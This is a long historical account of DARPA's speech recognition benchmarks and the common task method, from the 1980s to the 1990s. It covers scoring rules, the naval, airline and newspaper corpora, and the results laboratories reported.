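# DARPA's speech recognition evaluations and the common task method, 1986 to the 2000s

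## How speech research lost its funding and returned with a test attached, 1966 to 1986

From the mid-1980s into the 2000s, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, paid laboratories to build speech recognisers (programs that turn spoken words into text) and had them take the same tests at regular intervals. The National Bureau of Standards (NBS), a government laboratory that became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988, supplied the test recordings and scoring rules. Researchers now call this arrangement the common task method, or common task framework. Participants work on one defined task with shared data and take periodic, automatically scored tests on data that the organisers withhold until the test.

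During the 1950s and early 1960s, US agencies spent heavily on translating Russian by machine. In 1966 the National Academy of Sciences' Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, assessed that work in *Language and Machines*. The committee found machine translation slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, and saw no prospect of useful results soon. It did recommend funding linguistics and tools to help human translators. Funders mostly responded to the criticism, and American support for machine translation shrank to very little for years.

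Pierce turned to speech in 1969, in "Whither Speech Recognition?", a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. He argued that people recognise speech by knowing the language and guessing what a speaker is likely to mean, so a machine without that knowledge would stay confined to small vocabularies and careful talkers. He also criticised the field's conduct. He thought speech recognition attracted money much as schemes for turning water into gasoline did, and wrote that "to sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamor." The work, he said, "has been an experience, not an experiment." A researcher would build an elaborate system, it would fail in some obscure way, and nobody would learn anything that the next group could use.

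Pierce was hardly unfair about the technology. Olive's 2006 slides, *Language Research at DARPA*, describe the recognisers of the late 1960s as handling about ten words from a known speaker, with roughly 85% accuracy. But his complaint about experiments matters more here, because a testing regime can address it, whereas no test can settle in advance whether a machine needs to understand English to transcribe it.

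In 1971 Lawrence Roberts, who ran DARPA's computing office, committed $3 million a year for five years to a Speech Understanding Research programme, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. According to the National Academies' 1999 history, *Developments in Artificial Intelligence*, Roberts wanted a system that would handle 10,000 words from any speaker, but an advisory board called for 1,000 words, a quiet room, a limited number of speakers and a restricted subject. HARPY, a system from Carnegie Mellon University (CMU), came closest to the board's target in 1976 and may have beaten it. But nobody had worked out the details of the testing at the start, and a system that two other contractors had built together was never tested. Some researchers and DARPA managers concluded that the programme had failed, and DARPA dropped the five-year follow-on that Roberts had intended.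 The historian Roland (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, attributes the withdrawal to progress that looked inadequate to DARPA, but that judgment is hard to separate from the quarrel over measurement, because there was no agreed test of what counted as adequate.

### Where the neutral test came from

Work on fair comparison continued without DARPA. By 1980 several companies were selling recognisers for single words and short commands, and buyers had little besides the makers' own accuracy figures to judge them by. George Doddington and Thomas Schalk, two engineers at Texas Instruments, tested a range of these machines on the same recordings of 16 speakers saying 20 words. They published the comparison in 1981 as "Speech Recognition: Turning Theory to Practice". The worst machine made more than ten times as many errors as the best. Because the recordings were the same for every machine, easier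 speakers could not explain the difference.

David Pallett, an NBS researcher, became the main advocate of the idea inside government. In 1983, Baker, Pallett and Bridle presented *Speech recognition performance assessments and available databases*, which covered both measurement and recordings, at an engineering conference in Boston. Janet Baker had founded the recogniser company Dragon Systems with James Baker the year before. Pallett's longer treatment, "Performance Assessment of Automatic Speech Recognizers", appeared in the NBS journal in the autumn of 1985. Pallett granted that nobody could yet specify a definitive test of a recogniser, but argued that if testers used widely available recordings, followed shared procedures and documented everything, their results would have some predictive power, though limited. Pallett also offered the Texas Instruments recordings to DARPA's contractors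 as a benchmark.

In 1983 DARPA announced Strategic Computing, a ten-year, billion-dollar programme in machine intelligence, and large-scale speech funding resumed under it in 1984. Roland traces this reversal to 1978 and 1979, when researchers at CMU and MIT concluded that the sounds of speech were much easier to analyse than people had believed. Researchers then drew on two statistical tools. The first, the hidden Markov model, treats a word as a chain of unseen states, each of which tends to produce certain sounds, and takes its probabilities from recordings instead of from a phonetician's rules. The second, counts of which words follow which in ordinary English, helps when sound alone cannot settle the choice. "Right" and "write" sound the same, but "turn right" is far more common than "turn write".

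Some of this came from the programme DARPA cancelled. The National Academies credit DRAGON, a CMU system of the early 1970s, with pioneering hidden Markov models for continuous speech. Companies such as IBM kept investing in speech research after DARPA stopped.

The new speech effort had two branches. Texas Instruments was to combine the results of five contractors into a recogniser for a fighter cockpit, and CMU those of eight contractors into one for naval battle management. With that many groups at work in parallel, DARPA presumably wanted numbers it could lay side by side. Pallett (1987), in *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests*, leaves an unusually good paper trail of how it got them:

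- An anonymous Strategic Computing draft, dated 6 December 1985 and marked for official use only, identified the key issues in some detail. Its title refers to the evaluation of "generic artificial intelligence technology", so somebody at DARPA was thinking about more than speech.
- In June 1986 heavily annotated portions of the draft went to several sites, and in June and early July Pallett discussed them on visits with people from CMU, MIT, Texas Instruments, Dragon Systems and the research firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN).
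- On 29 August 1986 Pallett finished a draft of test procedures for continuous speech. Its structure followed the model in the 1985 NBS paper.
- DARPA's contractors discussed that draft at their meeting in the autumn of 1986, along with plans for a first test.

There are two explanations for why DARPA attached tests to the money this time. Mark Liberman, a linguist who has taken part in DARPA's language programmes since the mid-1980s, presents the tests in lectures as an answer to Pierce, because scoring everybody on hidden data protects a sponsor against glamour and deceit. The National Academies attribute them to the quarrel over the 1976 results, after which DARPA managers and researchers agreed on methods and criteria in advance. Both explanations could be true, and Pierce's letter surely had some influence. Still, written rules directly addressed a specific defect of the 1970s work,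 its lack of test rules. Liberman's version is a participant's recollection and, as the dates below suggest, needs checking.

### The parts of the method

In its developed form the method runs in this order.

1. The sponsor, the testers and the researchers agree on a task: what people will say, under what conditions, and what counts as a correct transcript.
2. The testers publish the scoring software, so that any laboratory can compute the official score on its own machine whenever it likes. This part was late. In the March 1987 test each site could still use its own scoring program if it kept to the written rules, and NBS used the results to evaluate alternative programs.
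3. Everyone receives the same training data, a corpus of recordings with transcripts. This was harder than it sounds. As *Information Technology Measurement and Testing Activities at NIST* recounts, the first corpora travelled on magnetic tapes that often proved unreadable, and the testers went through videocassettes and digital audio tape before they settled on CD-ROM.
4. At test time the testers release an evaluation set that no laboratory has seen. The laboratories run their own recognisers on it and send back the results.
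5. All of them then meet at a workshop, compare scores and disclose how their systems work. For 1987 Pallett asked for documentation of each system's grammar, architecture and hardware.

Nobody at NBS had to judge whether a design was clever, or even understand it. But the laboratories ran the recognisers themselves, so the procedure still depended on their not inspecting the test data.

The score that became standard is the word error rate. A scoring program lines up what the speaker said with what the recogniser put out and counts three kinds of mistake: substitutions (S), where one word replaces another; deletions (D), where a spoken word is missing; and insertions (I), where the recogniser adds a word that nobody said. With N the number of words actually spoken,

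$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Take an invented query to a naval database.

| Spoken | Output | Count |
|---|---|---|
| SHOW | SHOW | correct |
| ME | ME | correct |
| ALL | THE | substitution |
| SHIPS | SHIPS | correct |
| IN | IN | correct |
| THE | (nothing) | deletion |
| BERING | BERING | correct |
| STRAIT | STRAIT | correct |
| (nothing) | NOW | insertion |

The speaker said eight words and the recogniser made one error of each kind, so the word error rate is 3/8, or 37.5%. But the recogniser got six of the eight words right, so a laboratory could truthfully report 75% correct. The difference is the insertion, which "per cent correct" ignores. Extra words don't lower that percentage, but they can push the word error rate above 100%. The rules for March 1987 required the percentage of correct words and described the separate error counts as valuable but optional,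 so the word error rate was not yet the official measure.

The score also depends on how the two sentences are aligned. If they are compared strictly position by position, the missing THE pushes BERING and STRAIT out of place, which makes four errors and a rate of 50%. A scoring program looks for a better match than that. Fisher and Fiscus, in *Better Alignment Procedures for Speech Recognition Evaluation*, call alignment the "keystone step", since every other measure depends on it. The score depends, too, on what counts as a word. Under Pallett's conventions, HONG-KONG is one word but BERING STRAIT is two, because STRAIT is a geographic term. If BERING STRAIT counted as one word, the same output would have scored 3/7, about 43%. Neither choice is more correct, but the laboratories all needed to make the same one.

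The measure does not account for meaning. Omitting THE counts as much as omitting BERING, although only the second error would make the database search the wrong sea.

An error rate also says little until one knows how hard the task was, and for that the field uses perplexity: roughly, how many words the recogniser has to choose among at each point, given its grammar. Suppose a grammar leaves 2, 4 and 8 equally likely words at three successive points. The perplexity is the geometric mean of those numbers, the cube root of 64, which is 4. More generally, if a grammar assigns probability P to a text of N words, its perplexity on that text is

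$$P^{-1/N}$$

With a vocabulary of 1,000 words and no grammar, any word can follow any other and the perplexity is 1,000. A tight grammar can greatly reduce perplexity without improving how well the system recognizes sounds. Pallett therefore had the laboratories process the test sentences once with a grammar and once without, changing nothing else.

The remaining precaution is to divide the recordings into three sets. Builders estimate their models from the training set and tune the system on the development set, keeping changes that improve the score. The evaluation set is for the official test and is useful because nobody has tuned on it. A system adjusted to particular recordings will look better on those recordings than on new ones. The plan for the first naval corpus reserved about half the material for training and the rest for development and evaluation.

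Pallett also forbade laboratories to improve their results by running the test material repeatedly, but he let them reuse it to show the effect of a different grammar or algorithm. He recognized that enough of these comparisons would amount to training on the test material, leaving it of little use for the next round.

### Who ran the programme

Accounts of the common task method usually credit Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager. Liberman says Wayne arrived in 1985, in time to design it, but that date looks wrong. Roland says Wayne had managed the speech programme "since 1988". A contributors' note in AI Magazine (2020) gives Wayne's terms at DARPA as 1988 to 1992 and 2001 to 2005. The note accompanies an article Wayne wrote with Liberman, so the dates are unlikely to be a mistake by someone unfamiliar with his career.

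For the years before, Olive's slides include a timeline of DARPA's spoken language work from 1983 to 1996. It lists Robert Kahn, Duane Adams and Ronald Ohlander together at the start, followed by Allen Sears, Wayne, Doddington (the engineer of the 1981 comparison) and then Sears again. This order fits Roland's history, according to which Sears managed expert systems (programs that encode a specialist's rules) at DARPA from the last months of Kahn's tenure in 1985 until the tenure of Kahn's successor, Saul Amarel, ended in 1987.

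Sears is therefore the most likely manager of the speech work while Pallett was taking drafts from site to site, though Ohlander may still have been in charge when the anonymous draft appeared in December 1985. Pallett mentions "the DARPA Program Manager" at discussions in January 1987 but gives no name. Wayne could have contributed to the plans from another post, which would explain Liberman's memory, since AI Magazine describes a long career in the defence and intelligence communities. But when Wayne took over the programme in 1988, Pallett's rules were already in use and CMU and BBN had completed the first test.

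## The first shared test, on naval queries read aloud, 1986 to 1991

The first test used a corpus called Resource Management, made up of questions and commands that a naval officer might give a computer that keeps track of ships. According to *Combining Multiple Knowledge Sources for Continuous Speech Recognition* (Schwartz, Barry and colleagues, 1989), BBN's staff learned the subject in long discussions with people at the Naval Ocean Systems Center, a Navy laboratory, and then wrote about 1,000 sentences. They replaced ship names, ports and similar words with slots, which left some 950 patterns, and filled in each pattern about three times to get roughly 2,800 sentences. Texas Instruments replaced a few words that were too hard to pronounce and recorded people reading the sentences. Twelve people each read 600 training sentences for speaker-dependent systems, and 80 people each read 40 for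 speaker-independent systems. The vocabulary had 991 distinct entries.

The task was narrow, partly because DARPA had promised the Navy a recogniser for battle management and partly because the recognisers of the time could not have handled much more. The vocabulary was about the size that DARPA's advisers had asked for in 1971. Because the list of words was closed, no recogniser could fail merely because its dictionary lacked a word. There was also no large body of real queries from officers to work from, because the naval computer they would address did not yet exist. IBM, by contrast, could use 250 million words of text to estimate which words follow which in office letters.

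The test sentences resembled one another far more than real requests would. BBN built a grammar from the training patterns, and it accepted none of the patterns BBN had held back. Most of the new sentences later recorded at the naval laboratory fell outside both that kind of grammar and the looser one that became standard in the tests. Even a grammar that BBN had designed to generalise failed to cover about a quarter of the new sentences that used the same vocabulary. Resource Management could therefore show whether one recogniser transcribed these sentences better than another, but it was a poor guide to how either would perform on a ship.

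### The test of March 1987

The original plan allowed 1,200 test sentences for each kind of recogniser. In January 1987 the laboratories, NBS and DARPA's programme manager agreed to cut this to 100, given how slowly the systems ran and how well they were expected to perform.

To choose speakers for the speaker-independent test, Pallett asked SRI, a research institute in California, whether any of about 16 candidates sounded unusual. SRI found three groups of similar speakers and three people who fitted none of them, and Pallett included one of those three among the final ten. The speaker-dependent test used only four speakers, because BBN wanted all 600 training sentences from each test speaker and Texas Instruments had not finished recording everybody.

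NBS sent out the recordings in the last week of February. BBN ran its speaker-dependent recogniser, BYBLOS, on 25 sentences from each of the four speakers and reported at the March meeting. CMU ran a speaker-independent system called ANGEL on ten sentences from each of the ten speakers and reported about a month later. Each laboratory chose its own grammar and scored the output with its own software, and there were no limits on the training material for speaker-independent systems.

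Nobody could have ranked BYBLOS against ANGEL from these results, because the two systems had processed different sentences from different people, and only BYBLOS had trained on the voices in its test. The scores were also hard to compare because CMU's output contained entries such as CITRUS-1, apparently one of several pronunciations of "citrus", and BBN's system treated San Diego as two words where the official list had one.

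The other half of the test involved "live talkers", three people who visited both laboratories and read 30 sentences each into the same model of microphone that Texas Instruments had used. The first talker read all 30 for later processing. The other two were supposed to wait for the machine to recognise each sentence before reading the next. After half an hour the machines had got through only three to five sentences, and the talkers read the rest without waiting.

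By the next round BBN had moved BYBLOS to a parallel computer, and all three visitors finished their 30 sentences within half an hour. The visitors were Pallett, Sears (probably the programme manager) and Tice DeYoung, and each had spent up to an hour in July reading training sentences to the system. With a grammar that BBN had supplied, the system's word error rates for the three were about 5%, 4.4% and 12%, respectively.

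NBS dropped the live tests in 1988 because they needed special equipment and a lot of travel, and by then they had served their purpose. Pallett (1988), in *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures for the June 1988 DARPA Benchmark Tests*, reports that visitors' error rates were comparable to those for the recorded speakers, but higher than for some of the practised speakers whom laboratories used in demonstrations. BBN's figures from early 1987 suggest how large that difference could be. With no grammar, BYBLOS was 87% accurate on two speakers from BBN and 65% accurate on the four from Texas Instruments, so a sponsor who had seen only BBN's speakers would have thought the system much more accurate than it was for others. BBN attributed at least part of the gap to its own people speaking more carefully.

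### How NBS tightened the rules

After March, NBS collected scoring programs from BBN, CMU, Texas Instruments and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and combined their best features. It distributed the result for the October 1987 test, and from then on everyone counted errors the same way.

The June 1988 test removed most of the choices still left to laboratories. NBS issued one set of 300 sentences, 25 from each of 12 speakers, for both speaker-dependent and speaker-independent recognisers. Every laboratory had to run it once with no grammar and once with BBN's word-pair grammar, which listed the words that could follow each word and had a perplexity of about 60. Eight of the 12 test speakers also appeared in the speaker-independent part of the corpus, so a speaker-independent system might have trained on their speech. Researchers from several DARPA sites met in May and agreed on a standard training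 set of 72 other speakers.

A recogniser without a grammar cannot choose between homophones such as "right" and "write", so a smaller change in June 1988 made the scoring program accept either. The rule came from Kai-Fu Lee's doctoral work at CMU. It was sensible, but it made scores without a grammar look slightly better than they would have in 1987.

Pallett acknowledged that he had described the choice of sentences in the first rounds as random, when NBS had usually taken the first 25 on each speaker's tape. People tend to read carefully at the start of a session and more casually later, so the March test probably used easier speech than a random draw would have. The June 1988 test again used consecutive blocks of sentences, possibly from later in the sessions.

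For the October 1987 test, NBS also reused 40 "difficult" sentences, all of which BYBLOS had got wrong under at least one condition in March. They were meant to make gradual progress easier to demonstrate. This was an odd choice, because sentences selected for a system's mistakes leave more room for improvement than for decline, and they lower the overall score. Nobody completed the planned analysis of progress.

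### Hunt's objection to the scoring program

Melvyn Hunt, a researcher at the National Research Council in Ottawa, found a deeper problem in the standard scoring software. The program aligns the recogniser's output with the correct sentence in the way that gives the lowest total penalty. A deletion and an insertion carry the same penalty, and the two together carry a larger penalty than a substitution. If a recogniser misses a word and separately adds a wrong word nearby, it has made two errors. But the program compares only the two strings of words, so it pairs the added word with the missing one to get a lower penalty and counts a single substitution.

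Hunt simulated eight-word sentences with a 1,000-word vocabulary so that he would know the true errors and could compare them with the scored ones.

| Simulated output | Measure | True rate | Scored rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Insertions | 2.54% | 2.46% |
| Good | Deletions | 1.66% | 1.58% |
| Poor | Words correct | 19.0% | 19.4% |
| Poor | Insertions | 100% | 73.2% |
| Poor | Deletions | 26.9% | 0.16% |

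In the poor output, the scoring program pairs nearly every deletion with an insertion and counts the two as one substitution. This lowers the deletion rate from 26.9% to 0.16% and the insertion rate from 100% to 73.2%. The two rates fall by about the same amount because the lengths of the two strings fix the difference between them. As a result, a true word error rate of about 181% is scored as about 154%.

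Hunt concluded that the percentage of words correct was the more reliable measure, since it hardly changed. But that percentage ignores insertions. The alternative was to mark by hand when each word in the recordings began and ended, but NBS judged the labour too expensive for the gain in accuracy, particularly for good systems.

That was a reasonable decision for the recognisers that mattered. The bias Hunt described made bad systems look better but barely affected good ones, so it could shrink the gap between them but was unlikely to reverse their order. His example of a poor system did, however, imitate real results from October 1987, in which only 20% of words were correct and insertions alone came to 75%. Only BBN and CMU reported results that month, and BBN's BYBLOS averaged 32% errors without a grammar, so the poor results almost certainly came from CMU, and probably from its ANGEL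 system.

### What the systems scored

BYBLOS has the longest run of figures. A 1988 conference paper by Kubala, Chow and colleagues, which Schwartz and colleagues append to their report, gives word error rates of 1.4%, 7.5% and 32.4% at perplexities of 9, 62 and 1,000. Only the grammar changed, while the recogniser and the speakers' voices stayed the same. BBN's earlier experiments had suggested that errors grow with the square root of the number of words to choose from. That rule predicts a fourfold rise between perplexities of 62 and 1,000, which is about right. Between 9 and 62, errors rose by about twice the predicted factor.

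The speaker-dependent results over two years were as follows.

| Test | Word-pair grammar | No grammar |
|---|---|---|
| March 1987 | 10.1% | 35% |
| October 1987 | 7.5% | 32% |
| June 1988 | 3.4% | 16.2% |
| February 1989 | 2.9% | 15.3% |

BBN said errors halved in 1988 because it had rewritten its system to run on faster workstations, which let its researchers add new measurements of the sound and try many more settings. Much of that is surely right, but the test had also changed. The October set included the 40 difficult sentences, which the June set lacked, and the new homophone rule improved scores on the tests run without a grammar.

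The February 1989 results also show that small differences in error rate meant little. BBN's new method of smoothing its probabilities cut the error rate on the June 1988 sentences from 3.4% to 2.7%, but raised it from 2.9% to 3.1% on the new sentences. With 300 sentences of about eight words each, that rise amounts to about five words.

NIST, as NBS had become, responded by adding significance tests. One of them, the McNemar test, counts only the sentences that one system got entirely right and the other did not. If the systems are equally good, these should divide about evenly. *DARPA Resource Management Benchmark Test Results June 1990* (Pallett, Fiscus and Garofolo, 1990) reports that the best speaker-dependent systems from BBN and Lincoln Laboratory split them 27 to 28. In the speaker-independent test, CMU beat AT&T by 76 to 51, a significant difference.

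In the same round, BBN and Lincoln Laboratory each trained a system on 600 sentences per speaker and then on 2,400. Both systems had an error rate of 3.1% with the smaller amount. With the larger amount, BBN's rate fell to 1.7% and Lincoln Laboratory's to 1.5%. Quadrupling the speech from each speaker roughly halved the errors, but there was no measurable difference between the two laboratories' designs.

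### SPHINX, ANGEL and the hidden Markov model

At CMU, Lee built SPHINX, a speaker-independent recogniser based on hidden Markov models. Another CMU system, ANGEL, relied more on phoneticians' knowledge of how to identify speech sounds. *CMU SPHINX Tests (Prior to May 1988)*, a note from the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes the corpus, records that Lee tested SPHINX on 150 sentences from the March and October 1987 sets. These sentences overlapped with the material CMU had used for ANGEL. CMU continued with SPHINX, and ANGEL does not appear in the official tables of 1990 and 1991.

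SPHINX also gained from BBN's experience. BBN had been surprised to find that BYBLOS worked best with a single pronunciation for each word, because its sound models already captured most of the variation. SPHINX had been using many pronunciations, and CMU removed the alternatives at BBN's suggestion. Schwartz and colleagues say that its performance "improved dramatically". They had an interest in showing that their advice worked, but little reason to exaggerate a competitor's progress.

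By February 1991 several more laboratories had joined the speaker-independent test, including AT&T, which had no DARPA contract. Pallett (1991) gives the results in *Session 2*.

| Laboratory | Type of model | Word-pair grammar | No grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMU (SPHINX) | Hidden Markov | 3.6% | 17.0% |
| BBN (BYBLOS) | Hidden Markov | 3.8% | 18.8% |
| MIT Lincoln Laboratory | Hidden Markov | 4.4% | 19.7% |
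| SRI | Hidden Markov | 4.8% | 17.6% |
| AT&T | Hidden Markov | 5.2% | 20.7% |
| MIT Laboratory for Computer Science | Segment-based | 8.0% | none reported |
| Boston University | Segment-based | 9.7% | none reported |

The two segment-based systems, which first look for stretches of speech that might be single sounds and then classify them, made roughly twice as many errors as the others. Hidden Markov models were clearly ahead on this task in these years, but the table doesn't support a broader conclusion because the systems differed in other ways. Boston University's models took no account of neighbouring sounds, and that alone could greatly increase errors. When a company called SSI tested its recogniser with hidden Markov models in June 1990, the error rate was 15.6% with models that ignored neighbouring sounds and 8.0% with models that allowed for them.

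### Whether the progress was real

Laboratories often reused the old test sets. BBN tuned BYBLOS on the October 1987 sentences before the June 1988 test. Lee took some of SPHINX's training speakers from the part of the corpus reserved for evaluation. For October 1989, NIST encouraged laboratories to rerun part of the February set alongside the new one. In 1990 it warned that some retest scores might have benefited from repeated use of the same sentences.

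BBN's best-known improvement was measured on a reused test set. Its speaker-independent system had an error rate of 6.5% on the February 1989 set in June 1990, and 4.2% on the same set by early 1991. *BYBLOS Speech Recognition Benchmark Results* (Kubala, Austin and colleagues, 1991) credits three changes, each of which helped a little: adding measurements of how the sound was changing, representing sounds with smooth distributions throughout training, and building separate models for men and women. This is hill climbing, and some of the gain could have come from fitting the old sentences. But the same system had an error rate of 3.8% on the unseen February 1991 set. Although the sets may have differed in difficulty, a system that had only learned the old test should have done noticeably worse on a new one.

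Kubala and colleagues also tested the speaker-independent system on four people who were not native speakers of American English, one of them British. Word error rates ranged from 22% to 45%, against about 4% for the usual speakers. After the system had adapted to 40 sentences from each person, their average error rate fell from 31.7% to 6.5%. Testing on withheld recordings had protected the results against tuning to particular sentences, but it could not reveal a weakness with accents that the corpus barely contained.

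By then researchers disagreed about how useful Resource Management still was. Hy Murveit of SRI thought that speaker-independent systems were reaching the limits of the larger standard training set, which had 3,990 sentences, while Richard Schwartz of BBN pointed to steady progress. But BBN had already proposed a looser grammar, with a perplexity of about 100, because the best systems made too few errors on the word-pair test for anyone to measure the differences between them reliably.

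## Harder tests, from airline questions to telephone conversation, 1989 to the 2000s

DARPA started work on a harder task before it had finished with the naval one. In 1989 its contractors began working out how to score ATIS, the Air Travel Information System, in which people ask a computer about flights in their own words. Tests of newspaper dictation followed in 1992, and tests of telephone conversations and news broadcasts came later in the decade. Error rates jumped with each new task, often to several times those on the old one, and the laboratories then spent some years bringing them down.

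### Airline questions and how to mark the answers

Resource Management had tested only transcription, but in ATIS the computer also had to find the information the speaker wanted. Price, in *Evaluation of Spoken Language Systems*, explains that the organisers chose air travel because the Official Airline Guide was a real, public database, most people understood the subject, and the task could be expanded as systems improved.

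No working system existed for people to talk to, so the collectors simulated one. Each volunteer received a problem, such as planning a business trip to four cities for a client who enjoyed flying on different kinds of aircraft, and asked questions through what looked like a computer. One hidden person typed out each question while another looked up the answer. The resulting speech was far messier than the speech in Resource Management. Pallett records that one speaker in the February 1991 test said "uh" 24 times in 12 sentences and had a word error rate of 50%.

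Researchers had no agreed notation for the meaning of a sentence, and some systems had no internal representation that could be compared with another's. The laboratories therefore agreed to compare what each system retrieved from a common database. Boisen and Bates described the procedure in *A Practical Methodology for the Evaluation of Spoken Language Systems*. Annotators wrote a database query for each test question and stored its result as the reference answer, and a program checked the systems' answers against it.

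Suppose the question is "When does American Airlines flight 152 arrive?" and the database shows that the flight leaves Boston at 9:20, reaches Chicago at 10:15 and serves a snack. The minimum answer is the flight's database identifier and its arrival time. The maximum answer adds details that a sensible clerk might include, such as the airline and flight number. A correct answer must contain everything in the minimum and nothing beyond the maximum.

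| Answer returned | Mark |
|---|---|
| Identifier, 10:15 | Right |
| Identifier, American Airlines, 152, 10:15 | Right |
| Identifier, 9:20 | Wrong (no arrival time) |
| Identifier, 10:15, snack | Wrong (meals are outside the maximum) |
| "No answer" | Counted separately |

The maximum was added because the early tests did not penalize extra columns. A system could print the whole record for flight 152 and be marked right whether the question was about its departure, its arrival or its food. Some participants suspected others of doing this. Bob Moore and Eric Jackson of SRI wrote a procedure that derived the maximum from the annotators' query, and NIST adopted it for the February 1992 test.

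Agreeing on what questions meant took more work than comparing answers. The laboratories had to decide, for example, whether a "direct flight" from Boston to Dallas could stop in Chicago, and whether a snack was a meal. They wrote their decisions into a document called the Principles of Interpretation, which grew to about 60 points. It defined "afternoon" as noon to six, and a flight "between" two cities as a flight from the first to the second. Where a question had two reasonable readings, annotators prepared an answer for each and the scoring program accepted either. A system could therefore answer "Are there flights from Boston to Philly?" with a yes or a list of flights. Hirschman, Bates and colleagues report in *Multi-Site Data Collection and Evaluation in Spoken Language Understanding* that only some ten pages of rules were needed for about 10,000 utterances.

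Follow-up questions were harder to handle. "Which of them serve lunch?" can't be answered without knowing which flights the speaker has just seen. At first NIST scored only questions that made sense alone, which excluded about half of what people said. In February 1991 it tried 38 pairs of questions, supplying the earlier one as context and scoring the later one. From February 1992 the systems received whole sessions in order, without labels showing which questions depended on others. Of the 1,002 utterances in the November 1992 test, 43% stood alone and 25% needed context. The other 33% didn't count toward the score for understanding because they still had no reference answer. They were too vague, fell outside the database or had some similar defect.

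### The price of a wrong answer

In November 1990 the committee running the tests decided, on what Pallett calls "intuitive grounds", that a wrong answer was twice as bad as none:

$$\text{weighted error} = 2 \times \%\,\text{wrong} + \%\,\text{no answer}$$

A system with 70 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 10 refusals out of 100 had a weighted error of 50%. Under this rule, if a system's chance of being right is p, a guess adds 2(1 − p) to the weighted error count on average and a refusal adds 1, so guessing lowers the expected error only when p is above one half.

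In 1993 the programme manager dropped the double penalty. A guess then cost 1 − p, which is never more than a refusal, and a developer interested in the score had no reason to let a system refuse. Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, in *1993 Benchmark Tests for the ARPA Spoken Language Program*, report that most developers appeared to change their strategies and that systems made little use of "no answer" that year. (DARPA was called ARPA from 1993 to 1996.)

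Some evidence indicated that the old penalty had been too heavy. Hirschman and colleagues cite an experiment in which users of one system noticed its errors before their next question 90% of the time. In the other cases they lost several turns before recovering. These results suggested a weight of about 1.25, at which a system would improve its score by guessing whenever its chance of being right exceeded one in five. But the estimate counts only lost turns, and a traveller who never noticed the mistake might book the wrong flight.

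The change of rule makes the results awkward to compare. The June 1990 trial tested the procedure more than the systems, and only CMU attempted it from speech. For February 1991, Boisen and Bates give 45% as one of the better error rates. The best later results, for all questions that had reference answers, were these:

| Test | From a typed transcript | From speech | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1992 | 30.1% | 43.7% | Weighted |
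| November 1992 | 6.5% | 11.0% | Unweighted |
| Late 1993 | 9.3% | 13.2% | Unweighted |

*DARPA February 1992 ATIS Benchmark Test Results*, by Pallett, Dahlgren and colleagues, gives the February 1992 figures. Wrong answers counted double, but even if every failure that month was a wrong answer, every system working from speech must have failed on at least about 22% of the questions. The best failure rate therefore fell by about half or more in the nine months to November, unless the November questions were easier. The rise in 1993 probably doesn't mean that systems got worse. On questions that stood alone, the best error rate from speech fell from 10.2% to 8.9%, while on follow-up questions it rose from 12.5% to 17.5%. NIST suggested that additions to the rulebook had led annotators to include difficult follow-ups that they would earlier have set aside as unanswerable.

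People had to do a great deal of work before the tests could be marked automatically. In February 1992 the laboratories filed 122 challenges to the reference material, and the adjudicators changed it for 125 utterances, about 13% of the test. Most of the changes corrected software faults, annotation errors or bad transcripts, but 20 involved disagreements over what a question meant or how its context applied.

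A system could also get the right answer after misunderstanding the question. Hirschman and colleagues describe a system that hears "Tuesday" as "Wednesday". If the flights run daily, it fetches the same flights and gets full marks, although a user who sees "Wednesday" on the screen will reasonably distrust the answer. More seriously, the program marked any question from the computer as wrong, because only database answers could be right. A system lost marks if it asked "Which day do you want to travel?", as a good travel agent would. Several laboratories began to maintain demonstration systems that differed from their test entries.

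In October 1992 the group tried another method. Five laboratories each had eight people solve four travel problems on a live system, while evaluators judged every exchange and timed the result. Two evaluators agreed about 90% of the time. But some volunteers were better at the puzzles than others, and each laboratory had recruited its own, so nobody could separate the quality of a system from the skill of its users. Fixed recordings avoided that problem but left out conversation.

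### Newspaper dictation and the demand for data

By early 1991 Charles Wayne, then the programme manager, was planning to enlarge ATIS and replace Resource Management, as he wrote in *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs*. Resource Management had artificial sentences and a small vocabulary. ATIS had natural speech, but collecting it required volunteers, hidden operators and painstaking transcription. According to Doddington, in *CSR Corpus Development*, the main reason for starting another corpus was that ATIS speech cost too much to collect in the quantities that statistical recognisers needed.

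The solution was to have people read the *Wall Street Journal* aloud. A collection of 50 million words from the paper was already in electronic form, enough to estimate which words follow which, and the text a person read could serve as the transcript unless the reader made a mistake. Janet Baker of Dragon Systems led the design. The planners had dictation in mind, and they argued over whether readers should say "comma" and "period" as people dictating usually do. In the end, they recorded half the corpus with spoken punctuation and half without.

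Doddington says the committee wanted most of the training speech to be read, for economy, and most of the test speech to be spontaneous, for realism. But only about 200 of the roughly 1,200 speaker-independent test sentences prepared for the February 1992 trial were spontaneous, and in 1993 spontaneous dictation was optional.

The committee also failed to agree on one set of conditions for the 1992 trial. Some members wanted laboratories to train on whatever they liked, while others thought comparisons would mean nothing without a common training set. Four laboratories sent in 22 sets of results after barely a month with the test recordings. Pallett, in *DARPA February 1992 Pilot Corpus CSR "Dry Run" Benchmark Test Results*, gives only the best score in each category and names no laboratory. For speaker-independent systems and speech without spoken punctuation, they were:

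| Material | Best word error rate |
|---|---|
| Newspaper text, 5,000-word vocabulary | 17.1% |
| Newspaper text, 20,000-word vocabulary | 37.9% |
| Spontaneous dictation | 55.8% |
| The same dictation, read back later | 50.2% |

CMU had reached an error rate of 3.6% on naval queries a year earlier. The last two rows are the most informative, although they come from a single laboratory. Reading the dictated sentences back removed the hesitations of composing aloud but kept the same words, and it lowered the error rate by only about five and a half points. Most of the extra difficulty apparently came from what people chose to say. Their sentences contained more than twice as many words outside the 20,000-word list as the newspaper passages did.

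Recordings on this scale needed a permanent supplier, so in 1992 DARPA paid to establish the Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC) at the University of Pennsylvania, with Liberman as director. The LDC's job was to commission language data and distribute it to members. NIST had arranged the pilot recordings itself, but for the 1993 tests SRI recorded a much larger set under contract to the LDC. The training and development material filled 31 CD-ROMs.

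### The hub and the spokes

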